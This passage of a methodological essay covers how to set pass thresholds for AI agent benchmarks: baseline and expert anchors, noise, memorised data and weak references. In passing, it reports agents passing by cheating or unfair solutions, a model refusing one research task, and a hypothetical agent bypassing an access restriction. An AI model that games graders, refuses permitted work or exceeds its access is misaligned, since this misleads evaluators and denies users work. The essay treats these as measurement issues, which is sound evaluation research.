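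The value of a fact also depends on what else the planner knows. The 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353 for a planner who has only the records, but 0.007 for one who knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret rises from 0 for the first planner to 0.141 for the second. If a benchmark withholds several files, passing a threshold set above the expert's score without any of them shows only that the agent used something from the withheld set. To show that the agent used every file, the threshold has to be above the best score the expert can reach when any one file is missing.

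*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests the other side of the two-by-two table by keeping the data fixed and changing the method. It describes 129 biology problems with simulated data, each with between 3 and 13 points at which a plausible wrong choice leads to a different answer. Its ablations repeat the analysis with a wrong choice at one of these points, and the result must fall clearly outside the accepted range.

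One problem asks for the risk that a couple will conceive a child with an inherited disease after one partner has a negative screening test. The correct answer is 0.00277. An analyst could get it wrong by counting harmless DNA signals that resemble the disease variant, by assuming the test is equally sensitive for every ancestry group, or by estimating the other partner's risk only from people who have been tested, when the question is about everyone on the list.

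The tolerance in such a problem must exclude the nearest wrong answer, just as τ must be above *m*. OpenAI warns that if a problem is numerically too insensitive, an agent can make fundamental errors and still pass. Ablations only rule out errors that somebody thought of, so Li and Ho also run agents on draft problems and check the records for unintended routes to the answer.

The third example measures access to information separately from success. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records and gave three agents eight tasks based on real events there. Some runs gave the agent everything an employee in the relevant job could see, which was 775 files for some roles. Other runs gave it only the materials an expert had picked for the task, usually about nine. The 192 runs produced 1,728 judgements on individual grading criteria. For each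 judgement, Hua and Lian recorded whether the agent met the criterion and whether it had read the evidence the criterion depended on.

| | All the employee's files | Expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criterion passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criterion passed, when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |

Once agents had found the evidence, they did about equally well whether they had all the files or only the expert's selection. Hua and Lian calculated that agents with all the files would have passed 78.4% of the criteria if they had found the evidence as often as agents with the selection, who passed 76.9% in the raw counts. On this calculation, the difference in how often agents found the evidence accounts for the whole difference in pass rates.

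That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody assigned agents at random to find the evidence or miss it, and the criteria whose evidence they found among hundreds of files may also have been easier to meet. Hua and Lian call the pass rate after finding the evidence descriptive. The difference in overall pass rates is also uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points.

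Agents also sometimes passed criteria without reaching the listed evidence. When they had all the files, they failed 175 times without reaching it, and the published rates imply that they passed roughly 50 times without it. Hua and Lian point out that other correct routes may exist. If Hua and Lian had recorded only passes and failures, they couldn't have distinguished these passes from those where the agent found the evidence.

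### When the agent already knows the withheld data

Deleting a file from the environment doesn't remove what a language model learned about it in training. If the bicycle-rental data came from a well-known Kaggle competition, the model may have trained on it, along with discussions of which variables mattered and code from the best entries. It could then score above *m* without opening the weather file, and a carefully placed threshold would give the designer false confidence.

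Running the expert method on restricted data won't reveal this problem, because the expert's program has no such memory. The designer has to run each agent with the file deleted and no internet access. Nie and colleagues ran an extreme version of this check by withholding every data file. If an agent scores high without the file, it may be relying on memory or on an unusually good method, and the score alone can't show which. Either way, the threshold is too low to show that this agent used the file. Newer models may remember more, so the designer has to repeat the check for new agents.

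It is better to use data that no model can have seen. GeneBench-Pro uses simulated data and avoids well-known textbook examples and papers. Only ten of its 129 problems are public. Another 50 went to an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, and the remaining 69 are private.

Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *AssistedDS*, use simulated data in a design close to the restricted-data baseline. They generate ten tables from known formulas and hold back some of the useful variables. In a table about song popularity, the missing variables are the music-video budget and the tempo. They then offer the withheld variables to a language model as hints and measure how much the hints improve its predictions. Because they wrote the formulas, they know that the withheld variables affect the outcome, and the model can't have memorised the simulated values.

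Luo and colleagues subsample the original data for their Kaggle tasks to reduce overlap with data that may have been in a model's training set. This probably gives less protection than simulation, because a model that has memorized which variables the winning entries used can use them on any subset of the rows.

Most language models have learned that people cycle less in the rain, and the expert knows it too. Using this general knowledge is part of the skill because it helps predict rentals in any city, whereas remembering the rental figures for the days in the test set helps only with this task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its classification of the ways benchmarks expose information. It defines a task as overexposed if the task's public origin or familiar content gives away the answer, the best possible result or a nearly complete solution.

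### When the agent finds a substitute

An agent may also miss the withheld file and find the same information elsewhere. It could download weather records from another nearby station, or use umbrella sales to work out which days were wet. Passing a threshold above *m* shows that something raised the agent's score, but not whether it was the original file or one of these other sources.

Substitutes can be effective. Averaged over mathematics, code and medicine, the models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 43.51 without extra training. After training on the datasets selected by each of the five search systems, they averaged between 48.03 and 52.81. If the highest of these scores were the expert result and 43.51 were the baseline, the halfway threshold would be 48.16. Three of the other four selections would pass, and the fourth would miss by 0.13 points. A pass would therefore show that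 the agent had found useful datasets, but not that it had found the best ones.

Many benchmarks should reward an agent for finding substitute data. If the skill under test is finding data that improves a prediction, an agent that uses a different weather station has shown it. A substitute should count as success if the agent was allowed to use it, if it would also be available when doing the task in real life, and if it helps solve the problem without supplying the answer. The other station's records from past days meet this standard, but a published copy of the rental figures for the test days doesn't, because it supplies the answer, even if the agent found it through an ordinary web search.

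The classification in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* covers several sources that shouldn't count, including hidden test answers the agent could read and settings or descriptions that reveal something it was supposed to work out. Inspecting the source code of public software packages is ordinary work and doesn't invalidate a run.

Feedback from the scorer can also substitute for the missing data. In the planning tasks, GLM-5.3 Flash asked the operator only 0.6 questions per task on average, and its first plans had a loss of 0.98. After the operator rejected its plans and it revised them up to twice, the loss was 0.62. From a rejection, the agent learns that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan, without having asked a good question. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to judge how well a model asks questions. Benchmarks that give agents a score after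 every attempt have the same problem, and can partly avoid it by using separate data for the practice scores and the final score.

Designers can try to block substitutes. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) tests agents that search for data, and it excludes every site related to the test datasets from their web search. That stops an agent from downloading a copy from those sites, but it wouldn't stop it from finding different data with the same information.

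Some tasks are meant to test how an agent works under a restriction. In *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), agents may use only the documents they are authorised to see. They can still answer some questions in full, but for others they should give a partial answer and explain what is missing. An agent that bypassed the restriction to get the missing evidence would have failed at the job, even if its answer was accurate.

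If a benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can use one particular source, such as a company's own database, a solution that relies on a substitute shouldn't pass, even if the substitute is legitimate. The designer can run the expert method with the best substitute available and set the threshold above that score. If the substitute is nearly as good as the original, no threshold will separate the two, and the designer has to check which files the agent opened and whether its solution used them.

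## What if the baseline fails badly, or nearly matches the expert?

The formula for τ works well when the baseline gets a sensible score and the expert clearly beats it. If the baseline fails badly, its score may be so far below the expert's that an agent with no skill can reach the halfway point between them. If the baseline nearly matches the expert, the gap between their scores may be no larger than the random variation between runs, so many of the results depend on luck.

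### Baselines with no score, or a score of zero

A baseline that crashes, runs out of time or writes a file that the scorer rejects has no score, and recording the failure as 0 would be a mistake. Suppose a trivial predictor has an accuracy of 0.70 and the expert has 0.90. With *b* = 0, the halfway threshold is 0.45, and the trivial predictor passes easily. When lower scores are better, 0 is a perfect score, so the same mistake makes the threshold too strict. In the delivery-time example, where the expert's average error is 8 minutes, *b* = 0 gives a threshold of 4 minutes, and the expert solution fails.

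One failed run doesn't prove that a baseline is broken. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) twice rejudged 173 programs that agents had finished in *Accelerate Bench*, a benchmark in which agents speed up scientific programs. Ten of the programs passed the correctness checks once and failed them once, seven of them because their numerical results were close to the tolerance limit. A designer should therefore rerun a failed baseline before replacing it.

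If the baseline keeps failing, the designer can use the score for doing nothing instead. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent whose change breaks a program's tests as if it had left the program alone. The same rule would work for a baseline in a speedup task. In a prediction task, the closest equivalent to doing nothing is a trivial predictor.

A baseline can also run correctly and score exactly 0. That score is valid, but it breaks any formula that divides by *b* or takes its logarithm, including the logarithmic threshold τ = *b*(*e*/*b*)^α. Replacing 0 with a small number makes the threshold computable, but the result depends on the number chosen, and nothing about the task makes one choice more correct than another. If *e* = 1 and α = 0.5, then *b* = 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.1 and *b* = 0.0001 gives 0.01.

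Dong and colleagues had this problem with AlgoTune, where the baseline was a speedup of 0 and the upper anchor was the reference program's speedup of 1. They replaced the logarithmic score with log₂(1 + speedup), which equals 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. They used it for graded scores, but a pass threshold set halfway up this scale would pass any program with a speedup of at least 0.41, which could take up to 2.4 times as long as the reference. The new formula also loses the additivity that justified using logarithms. A twofold speedup and a fivefold speedup score a total of 4.17 separately, but the tenfold speedup they produce together scores only 3.46.

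Scores near zero can also distort averages. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's on each of its 498 tasks and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios. Because the harmonic mean divides by each ratio, tiny ratios can dominate the result. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues raise any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, but that minimum was too low. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* reports that each agent's ten worst tasks still carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. Raising the minimum to 0.5 changed the ranks of six of the eight agents compared.

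### A baseline worse than predicting the average

A baseline can also produce valid output that is far worse than a trivial predictor's. This does the most damage on metrics with no lower limit, such as R², which is common in tasks that predict a quantity:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the test set's average for every case scores 0. A model can score far below 0, for example by fitting a straight line to a few months of rapid growth and extending it over the next two years.

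Suppose the baseline has an R² of −3.0 and the expert has 0.60. The baseline's squared errors add up to four times those of predicting the average. The gap is 3.6, so the halfway threshold is −3.0 + 0.5 × 3.6 = −1.2. An agent that scores −0.5 passes, although it would have done better by predicting the average every time. Its normalised score of 0.69 also makes it look quite capable.

Raising α is a poor solution. Predicting the average has a normalised score of 3.0/3.6 = 0.83, so it would fail only if α were above 0.83. If the designer used the same α on tasks with sound baselines, agents would have to come close to the expert to pass.

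If the baseline fails badly, a metric with a natural minimum limits how low the threshold can fall. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent builds a model to predict events from patients' records. The agent passes if its model matches or beats a human-engineered one on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so the threshold would have been around 0.5 even if the human-engineered model had been useless. In the benchmark's cancer-survival tasks, an agent must beat two different reference models on all three metrics, so if one of those models had failed badly, the other would still have kept the threshold up.

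### Comparing the repairs

A designer whose baseline has an R² of −3.0 can repair the threshold in several ways. The table shows the results for two agents, using α = 0.5 where a repair includes it and assuming that the stronger baseline scores 0.20.

| Repair | Threshold | Agent at −0.5 | Agent at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | Passes | Passes |
| Use the logarithm of the squared error | −0.26 | Fails | Passes |
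| Raise *b* to the trivial predictor's score (0) | 0.30 | Fails | Passes |
| Build a stronger baseline | 0.40 | Fails | Fails |
| Require 80% of the expert's score | 0.48 | Fails | Fails |
| Drop the task | None | No result | No result |

Every repair that keeps the task fails the agent scoring −0.5. Some pass the agent scoring 0.35 and others fail it, because it does clearly better than predicting the average but falls well short of the expert.

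**Raising *b* to the trivial predictor's score** assumes the benchmark should give credit for everything between no skill and the expert's performance. A pass is then weak evidence that the agent used the withheld data, because part of the gap comes from method alone. The designer should also measure the trivial predictor's score instead of assuming it is 0. A real trivial predictor has to use the training data's average, which may differ from the test data's. If the two averages differ by half a standard deviation of the test values, the trivial predictor's R² is −0.25 and the threshold drops to 0.175.

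**Requiring 80% of the expert's score** is, on R², the same as using 0 as the baseline and setting α to 0.8, so it differs from the previous repair only in α. It assumes that a score of 0 represents no skill, which is false for many metrics. In the contract-renewal example, if the expert's accuracy is 0.97, the threshold is 0.776, and always predicting renewal passes with 0.95. The rule also fails when the expert's score is negative. If the expert's R² were −0.10 on a very hard task, the threshold would be −0.08, and the expert would not pass.

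**Building a stronger baseline** preserves the original comparison between restricted and full data, but it is hard to decide how much work to put into the baseline. The agent that scored 0.35 fails if the new baseline scores 0.20 but passes if it scores 0.10 or less, so an extra afternoon spent tuning the baseline could change the agent's result.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this in Accelerate Bench by setting the procedure for building their stronger baseline before any run. It could change compiler settings, processor instructions and the number of parallel threads, but not the source code. They used the fastest version that passed the public tests, and kept the unmodified program unless a new version was more than 2% faster. The unmodified program remained the baseline on 23 of the 32 tasks. On eight of those, the highest level of compiler optimisation had changed the program's numerical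 output enough to fail the checks.

The stronger baseline made a large difference on only one task, which involved the molecular simulation program GROMACS. Changing the program's settings made it 2.23 times as fast. Three runs by an agent using GPT-6 Astra had reached between 2.18 and 2.21 times the original speed, a large gain over the unmodified program but no improvement on the reconfigured one. Across the benchmark, using the stronger baseline lowered agents' scores by only 0.5 to 2.4 points out of 100.

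**Transforming the metric** assumes that the new scale describes progress better than the old one. On a logarithmic scale of squared error, each halving of the error earns the same credit. The baseline's squared error is 4.0 times that of predicting the average and the expert's is 0.4 times, so the threshold is √(4.0 × 0.4) = 1.26 times, or an R² of −0.26. That is much stricter than −1.2, but predicting the average still passes. Taking the square root of the squared error is a milder transformation. It gives a threshold of −0.73, so the agent at −0.5 also passes. Replacing every negative R² with 0 would solve the problem, but here it gives the same threshold as raising *b* to 0.

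**Dropping the task** is reasonable only if tasks with failed baselines are similar to the rest, and often they aren't. For example, a simple model may score −3.0 because the test data differ from the training data, and handling that difference could be one of the skills the benchmark is supposed to test.

For a general test of prediction, the trivial predictor is probably the best default because it is easy to run and requires few subjective choices. If the benchmark is meant to test whether agents find and use the withheld data, a stronger baseline is worth the extra work.

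### Choosing a repair before seeing agents' scores

Several of these repairs are defensible, so a designer who chooses between them after seeing agents' scores can change the results considerably. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and the baseline failed on ten of them. An agent passes 20 of the other 40. On the ten problem tasks, it passes seven with the most lenient repair and two with the strictest, so its overall pass rate is 54% or 44%. If the designer uses the lenient repair and then drops the three problem tasks the agent still fails, the pass rate rises to 27 out of 47, or 57%.

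This can happen even when designers don't intend to favour an agent. If an agent that everyone considers strong misses a threshold, they are likely to suspect a mistake and recheck the baseline. They have less reason to check a threshold that gives the result they expected. As a result, they will mostly revise thresholds that made strong agents look weak.

To avoid this, the designer can write down a rule before running any agents and apply it to every task. For example, the rule could replace *b* with the trivial predictor's score whenever the baseline does worse. This rule uses only those two scores, so agents' results can't influence it.

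Decisions to exclude tasks need the same protection. Liu and colleagues removed three candidate tasks from Accelerate Bench. ABINIT had no usable way to measure the program's running time, block15 had no usable baseline, and SolverChallenge24 had an unfixed problem with its timing resolution. The scorers for these tasks gave every program zero, so removing the tasks couldn't help one agent more than another.

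HealthAgentBench does exclude tasks based on agents' results. It discards a category of tasks if every evaluated agent passes every task in it. This is reasonable, because such a category can't distinguish between those agents. But the rule removes only successes, so it usually lowers those agents' pass rates on the final benchmark and can't raise them.

### When the gap is no larger than the noise

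Suppose the baseline's accuracy is 0.88, the expert's is 0.90, and an agent's score is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.89. An agent as good as the expert averages 0.90, one standard deviation above the threshold, so it fails 16% of the time. With α = 0.9, the threshold is 0.898, only a fifth of a standard deviation below the agent's average, and the agent fails 42% of the time.

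To see why in general, let σ be the standard deviation and Φ(*z*) the probability that a normally distributed score is less than *z* standard deviations above its average. An agent as good as the expert has an average score of *e*, and the threshold is (1 − α)(*e* − *b*) below that. Dividing this distance by σ gives:

P(expert-level agent fails) = Φ(−(1 − α)(*e* − *b*)/σ)

An agent no better than the baseline has an average of *b* and is α(*e* − *b*) below the threshold, so:

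P(baseline-level agent passes) = Φ(−α(*e* − *b*)/σ)

Raising α makes the second error rarer and the first more common. To keep both at or below 5%, each distance must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which gives a minimum gap:

*e* − *b* ≥ 1.645σ / min(α, 1 − α)

When lower scores are better, the same rule applies to the absolute value of the gap. The table shows the results for the example and the gap the designer would need.

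| α | Threshold | Expert-level agent fails | Baseline-level agent passes | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.890 | 16% | 16% | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 34% | 5% | 0.082 |
| 0.9 | 0.898 | 42% | 4% | 0.164 |

The actual gap of 0.02 is too small in every row. A high α needs a much larger gap because it puts the threshold close to the expert's score.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but the number of runs needed also depends on α. With α = 0.5, three runs of each agent are enough to bring both error rates below 5%, but with α = 0.9 the designer would need 68.

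These calculations assume that the designer knows *b* and *e* exactly. If each comes from a single run with the same standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold varies too, and the expert-level agent's failure rate at α = 0.5 rises from 16% to 21%. The baseline also has an 8% chance of outscoring the expert by luck, which would make the gap negative and give higher normalised scores to agents that do worse.

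### Minimum gaps in existing benchmarks

SWE-fficiency bases its minimum gap on noise, using the two-standard-deviation rule described earlier. The gap in the accuracy example is exactly that size, and at α = 0.5 it produces errors 16% of the time in each direction. The rule is reasonable for checking that the expert made a real improvement, especially since Ma and colleagues compare averages over repeated timings, but it would be too weak for a halfway threshold that judges agents on single measurements.

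The rule also depends on where the designer measures the noise. Ma and colleagues found that SWE-fficiency's scores varied by less than 0.5% when they repeated the evaluation on the same hardware. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* reran the expert solutions from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine, three times on each. On SWE-fficiency, the typical standard deviation across runs was 2.41 percentage points of running time, and the expert solutions to 411 of the 498 tasks met the benchmark's own minimum in all 12 runs.

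SWE-Perf did far worse. It had required the expert's improvement to be above 5% in a statistical test, but only 11 of its 140 tasks met that rule in every rerun. Most tasks failed because the improvements were small, with a median of just 0.03%, not because timing was unusually noisy. The typical standard deviation was 1.41 percentage points, lower than for the other two benchmarks. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, the expert solutions typically cut the running time by more than half, so a few points of noise made little difference to most tasks.

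A small gap is an even bigger problem for a graded score that divides by it. SWE-fficiency has a task where the expert's speedup is only 1.001. That speedup can meet the two-standard-deviation rule if the standard deviation is below 0.05% of the running time. On the logarithmic scale, matching the expert scores 1, but a 1% speedup scores about 10 and a twofold speedup scores 693. Dong and colleagues calculated that this task would make up a third of the benchmark's total score if they didn't limit each task's contribution.

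Counting only passes and failures prevents one task from dominating the average, but it doesn't make that task informative. With an expert speedup of 1.001 and α = 0.5, an agent needs a speedup of about 1.0005 to pass. Liu and colleagues submitted the 32 unmodified programs in Accelerate Bench to the scorer as if they were agents' solutions, and it measured speedups between 0.923 and 1.017. An agent that changes nothing could therefore pass the 1.001 task by luck. Scoring the unmodified baseline is an easy way to find out how large the gap between baseline and expert needs to be.

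Some designers instead set a fixed minimum, such as GSO's speedup of 1.2 for most tasks. Dong and colleagues also recommend choosing a margin in advance, and when they rescored SWE-fficiency they kept only the 430 tasks with an expert speedup of at least 1.2. A fixed minimum is less vulnerable to an underestimate of the noise, but it excludes tasks whose improvements are small but reliably measurable. It can also be too low for a very noisy task. A sensible rule would require the gap to exceed both the noise-based minimum for the chosen α and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

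Excluding tasks with a small gap between the baseline and the expert will tend to make the benchmark harder, because those are often the tasks on which agents do well compared with the expert. Ma and colleagues found that agents could match the expert on tasks where the expert's speedup was small, but struggled when it was large.

Sometimes the designer can widen the measured gap between the baseline and the expert instead of dropping the task. SWE-Perf measures speed with the software's existing unit tests, which may hardly use the code that the expert improved. Ma and colleagues wrote separate programs to exercise that code, which took about 200 hours for 1,041 candidate tasks. They also had a language model write such programs and compared the two on the same expert solutions. The human-written programs showed a larger speedup 76% of the time, and 47% of the model's programs showed no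 significant speedup. A designer who had relied on the model's programs could have concluded that many of these experts had barely sped up the code.

In a prediction task, the equivalent is a larger test set, which makes the scores more precise without changing the gap. If the gap is still too small, the withheld data may add little to the prediction, or the expert may have used the data badly. The designer should rule out the second explanation before dropping the task.

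## How far can the expert solution be trusted?

An expert solution proves that somebody reached a certain score, but a better expert might have scored higher. If the expert was in a hurry or didn't know a useful technique, the expert's score *e* is too low and agents pass more easily than the designer intended. The score can also be too high, usually because the expert knew something the agent can't find out.

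### How errors in the anchors reach the threshold

Because τ = (1 − α)*b* + α*e*, an error in *e* moves the threshold by α times that error, and an error in *b* moves it by (1 − α) times that error.

Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 0.70 and the expert solution 0.90, but a better expert with the same data and time could have reached 0.95. This 0.05 shortfall lowers the halfway threshold by 0.025, from 0.825 to 0.80, and the threshold at α = 0.9 by 0.045. If the baseline were 0.05 too low instead, the halfway threshold would also drop by 0.025, but the threshold at α = 0.9 would drop by only 0.005. A designer who chooses a high α should therefore spend most of the available effort on the expert solution.

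An agent that scores 0.81 passes the halfway threshold here only because the expert fell short. Its normalised score is also too high, at 0.55 (0.11/0.20) instead of 0.44 (0.11/0.25). The same error raises the normalised score of every agent above the baseline by a quarter.

Repeating the runs doesn't fix this kind of error. Twenty runs of a mediocre solution give a precise measurement of a mediocre score, so the standard error of τ will be small and falsely reassuring.

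On a logarithmic scale, if the expert's program takes twice as long as it needs to, the threshold time is 2^α times too long whatever the baseline, or 1.41 times at α = 0.5. On a linear scale, the effect depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 100 seconds, an expert time of 10 seconds where 5 was possible raises the halfway threshold from 52.5 to 55 seconds, an increase of only about 5%.

### Best attempt, median attempt or published record

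If several experts attempt a task, the designer has to decide whose score becomes *e*. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used the best attempt. The benchmark measures how well a model plans experiments and interprets the results on eight AI research tasks. The model only describes each experiment, and a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 specialists, who used the same coding agent and had the same limits as the models: 40 hours of computation on one H100 graphics processor (GPU) and 120 hours in total. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the average was three.

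Using the best attempt makes sense if *e* is meant to represent what a skilled person can achieve, since people misread instructions and pursue ideas that don't work out. But the best score tends to rise with the number of people who attempt the task. Suppose experts' scores on a task are normally distributed with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the baseline scores 0.70.

| Expert score used | Expected *e* | Threshold at α = 0.5 |
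|---|---|---|
| Median of many attempts | 0.860 | 0.780 |
| Best of 2 | 0.883 | 0.791 |
| Best of 3 | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| Best of 10 | 0.922 | 0.811 |

If the threshold is the best expert's result, a benchmark that recruits two people for some tasks and ten for others will have stricter thresholds on the second group, even if the tasks are equally hard. The median doesn't rise as more people are recruited, but it needs more than two or three attempts to be stable, and it tests whether the agent is as good as a typical specialist rather than the best one. Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between their human participants, so the choice between the best result and the median would probably have mattered in their benchmark.

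Part of a best score may also be luck. If three solutions are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the highest of the three will average about 0.008 above their true level. The designer can remove this error by rerunning the winning solution with new random seeds and using the average of those runs.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model's average over six runs per task with the best human attempt, which favours the humans. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, still scored higher, with a normalised score of 1.14 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.31), where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert solution. This score covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused the other one.

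An expert's score also depends on how much time and computation the expert had. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that their experts needed only 7% of the computation used by OpenAI's o1 to match its final results, or about three of the 40 hours. If the designers had stopped everyone after three hours, the human reference would have been roughly at the level of o1, a model from 2024.

Under equal limits on computation, an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert run, a designer could run the model 32 times and keep the solution that did best on practice data. The same agent could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the threshold is based on equal computation or equal spending.

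Unfamiliar tools can hold experts back too. An automated monitor in *TasteVal* rejects experiment descriptions that break the rules, and it rejected 5.6 per human run and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run. Three quarters of the human descriptions it rejected were too vague for the coding agent to carry out. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computation than in the first ten, so people were evidently still learning the system. Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider this clear evidence that the experts underperformed, because a rejection uses no computation. But it does use some of the expert's working time, and a practice task beforehand would be a simple precaution.

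AI help also raises *e*. The people who set METR's thresholds on RE-Bench could use AI tools. In *TasteVal*, experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but a language model wrote all their code. Specialists should have their usual tools if the benchmark is meant to show whether an agent can replace them, but the restriction in *TasteVal* is better for comparing human and machine judgement. Either way, an expert score from 2024 with AI help isn't equivalent to one from 2026, because the tools have improved.

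#### Published results

A designer who can't afford to hire experts can use the best published result instead. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIRS-Bench* for 20 machine-learning tasks taken from 17 papers. They started from public leaderboards and checked each record against the paper it came from. They also checked that the metric and the training and test split matched their task, and replaced the record if they found a better one. They built about 100 tasks this way and kept 20.

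These checks show that the reference score is real, but they can't show that anyone tried hard to get a high score on that dataset. Agents beat the published record on four of the 20 tasks, and the methods behind those records suggest why.

| Task | Published record | Method behind it | Best agent | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 0.905 | One language model, fine-tuned in the standard way | 0.931 | Two fine-tuned models, combined by a third |
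| Similarity of two sentences (correlation) | 0.85 | One fine-tuned model with a new training objective | 0.89 | Weighted average of three models |
| What a pronoun refers to (accuracy) | 0.85 | A 2020 result with the T5 model | 0.88 | Standard fine-tuning of a newer model |
| Demand for shared rides (average error, lower is better) | 1.185 | General forecasting model, not trained on this dataset | 1.153 | Small network trained on this dataset |

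Competitors routinely combine several models to gain a point or two, but researchers testing a single new idea have little reason to do so. An expert hired to maximize accuracy on the first task would probably have tried it. The difference of 0.026 would have raised a halfway threshold by 0.013. On the ride-sharing task, the record came from a model designed to work on many datasets without further training, so an agent that trained on the task's own data had an obvious advantage.

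Published records are sometimes much harder to beat. *NatureBench* (2026) uses results from papers in Nature-family journals as references for 90 tasks. The best of 12 agents matched the published result on fewer than half of the tasks, and no agent clearly beat it on more than 17.8%. A record's quality as an anchor probably depends on how many capable people have competed for it and whether the score was what they cared about.

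Records also go out of date. *AIRS-Bench* uses the latest public record from when it was published (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026), so its references stay fixed while methods improve. An agent that appeared a month after the benchmark averaged 0.909 on the pronoun task, where the record was 0.854, and 0.231 on a code-generation task, where the record was 0.187 (*AIRA_2*, 2026). Lupidi and colleagues acknowledge that the current record has become harder to find, partly because researchers publish so many papers and no shared platform collects the results. A designer may therefore start with a record that somebody has already broken.

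### How often agents beat the reference

If agents often beat the expert solution, it may be too weak. Dong and colleagues calculated how often this happened in the published runs of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reference | Models | Runs that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | A speedup of 1.1 over the original solver | 18 | 70.6% |
| ALE-Bench | Median human contestant | 145 | 47.8% |
| SWE-fficiency | The expert's speedup | 7 | 36.3% |
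| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 27 | 10.8% |
| METR's tasks | Human testers' result | 20 | 3.7% |

The reference differs by benchmark, so the percentages don't show which tasks are easiest or where agents are most skilled. On AlgoTune, a run beats the reference with any speedup above 1.1. On ALE-Bench, about half of the human contestants beat the median contestant by definition, so a rate of 47.8% suggests that the typical run was about as good as the typical contestant. A gold medal in a Kaggle competition is a far stricter standard. METR's figure is hard to interpret because METR released its scores capped at the reference, which probably hides many of the runs that went beyond it. (Such a cap can also change how well a benchmark ranks the best agents.)

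Dong and colleagues then looked at Terminal-Bench, where task authors write a solution for each task mainly to show that it can be done. They reran 13 tasks that are graded by comparing a quantity with a threshold, using four models and three attempts per task. Of the runs that passed, 69% beat the task author's solution. On a portfolio optimisation task, three of the models passed on every attempt. Two of them typically made the program 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the author's solution, but the third, Claude Opus 5, made it 10.9 times as fast. A designer who used the author's solution as *e* would have badly underestimated what was possible.

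Before concluding that a reference is weak, the designer should check that the winning runs are legitimate. Dong and colleagues found two runs in which an agent passed by cheating, and both had unusual values of the measured quantity. On another *AIRS-Bench* task, the agent in *AIRA_2* got a perfect score where the record was 0.962, and the paper attributes such perfect scores mostly to unfair solutions. A perfect result also gets an infinite score on the benchmark, because Lupidi and colleagues score a result by the negative logarithm of its distance from the best possible value, and that distance is zero.

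Even a legitimate win may say less than it seems to, because a faster program isn't necessarily one that the project's maintainers would accept.

#### Replaying the expert solutions

Sometimes the expert solution does not get its original score when somebody else runs it. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, from July 2026, tested this by running all 740 expert solutions from GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency 12 times each on different cloud machines. Six of the solutions could not complete every run, for reasons such as missing software or an instruction that some processors don't support.

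| Benchmark | Expert solutions | Faster than the original program in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own minimum in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf looks worst in the last column because most of its improvements were tiny to begin with. GSO's number is low for a different reason. Nearly all of its expert solutions were consistently faster than the original, but the replay required every performance test for a task to meet GSO's minimum speedup in every run. A solution with large gains on most tests can therefore fail because of one test on one machine. For 39 tasks, the reference met GSO's original standard everywhere. Many of the other 63 may still have a useful expert solution if the designer measures it on the machine that runs the agents.

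The study then looked at ten public submissions for each of the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency that had passed all the replays. At least one submission matched or beat the expert solution on 384 tasks (85%), and at least one beat the original program on 449.

The 384 tasks show that the expert's speedup isn't the limit of what is possible on most of this benchmark material, even though the experts were developers who knew the software well. They don't show that agents match the expert 85% of the time, because taking the best of ten submissions is a generous test. On SWE-fficiency, the ten submissions together matched the expert on 354 of 411 tasks (86%), but none of the eight submissions that the study ranked beat the expert on more than 259 of the full 498 (52%).

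On the 66 remaining tasks, the best submission typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. The study suggests that future benchmarks may need stronger references to keep distinguishing good agents from one another. Stronger references would help most when the threshold is close to the expert's level, since a run that reaches 85% of a large speedup already passes a halfway threshold.

### When the expert knows too much

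The opposite error, an *e* that is too high, is harder to notice because agents fail and the task simply looks difficult. When *e* is too low, agents beat it and somebody eventually asks why.

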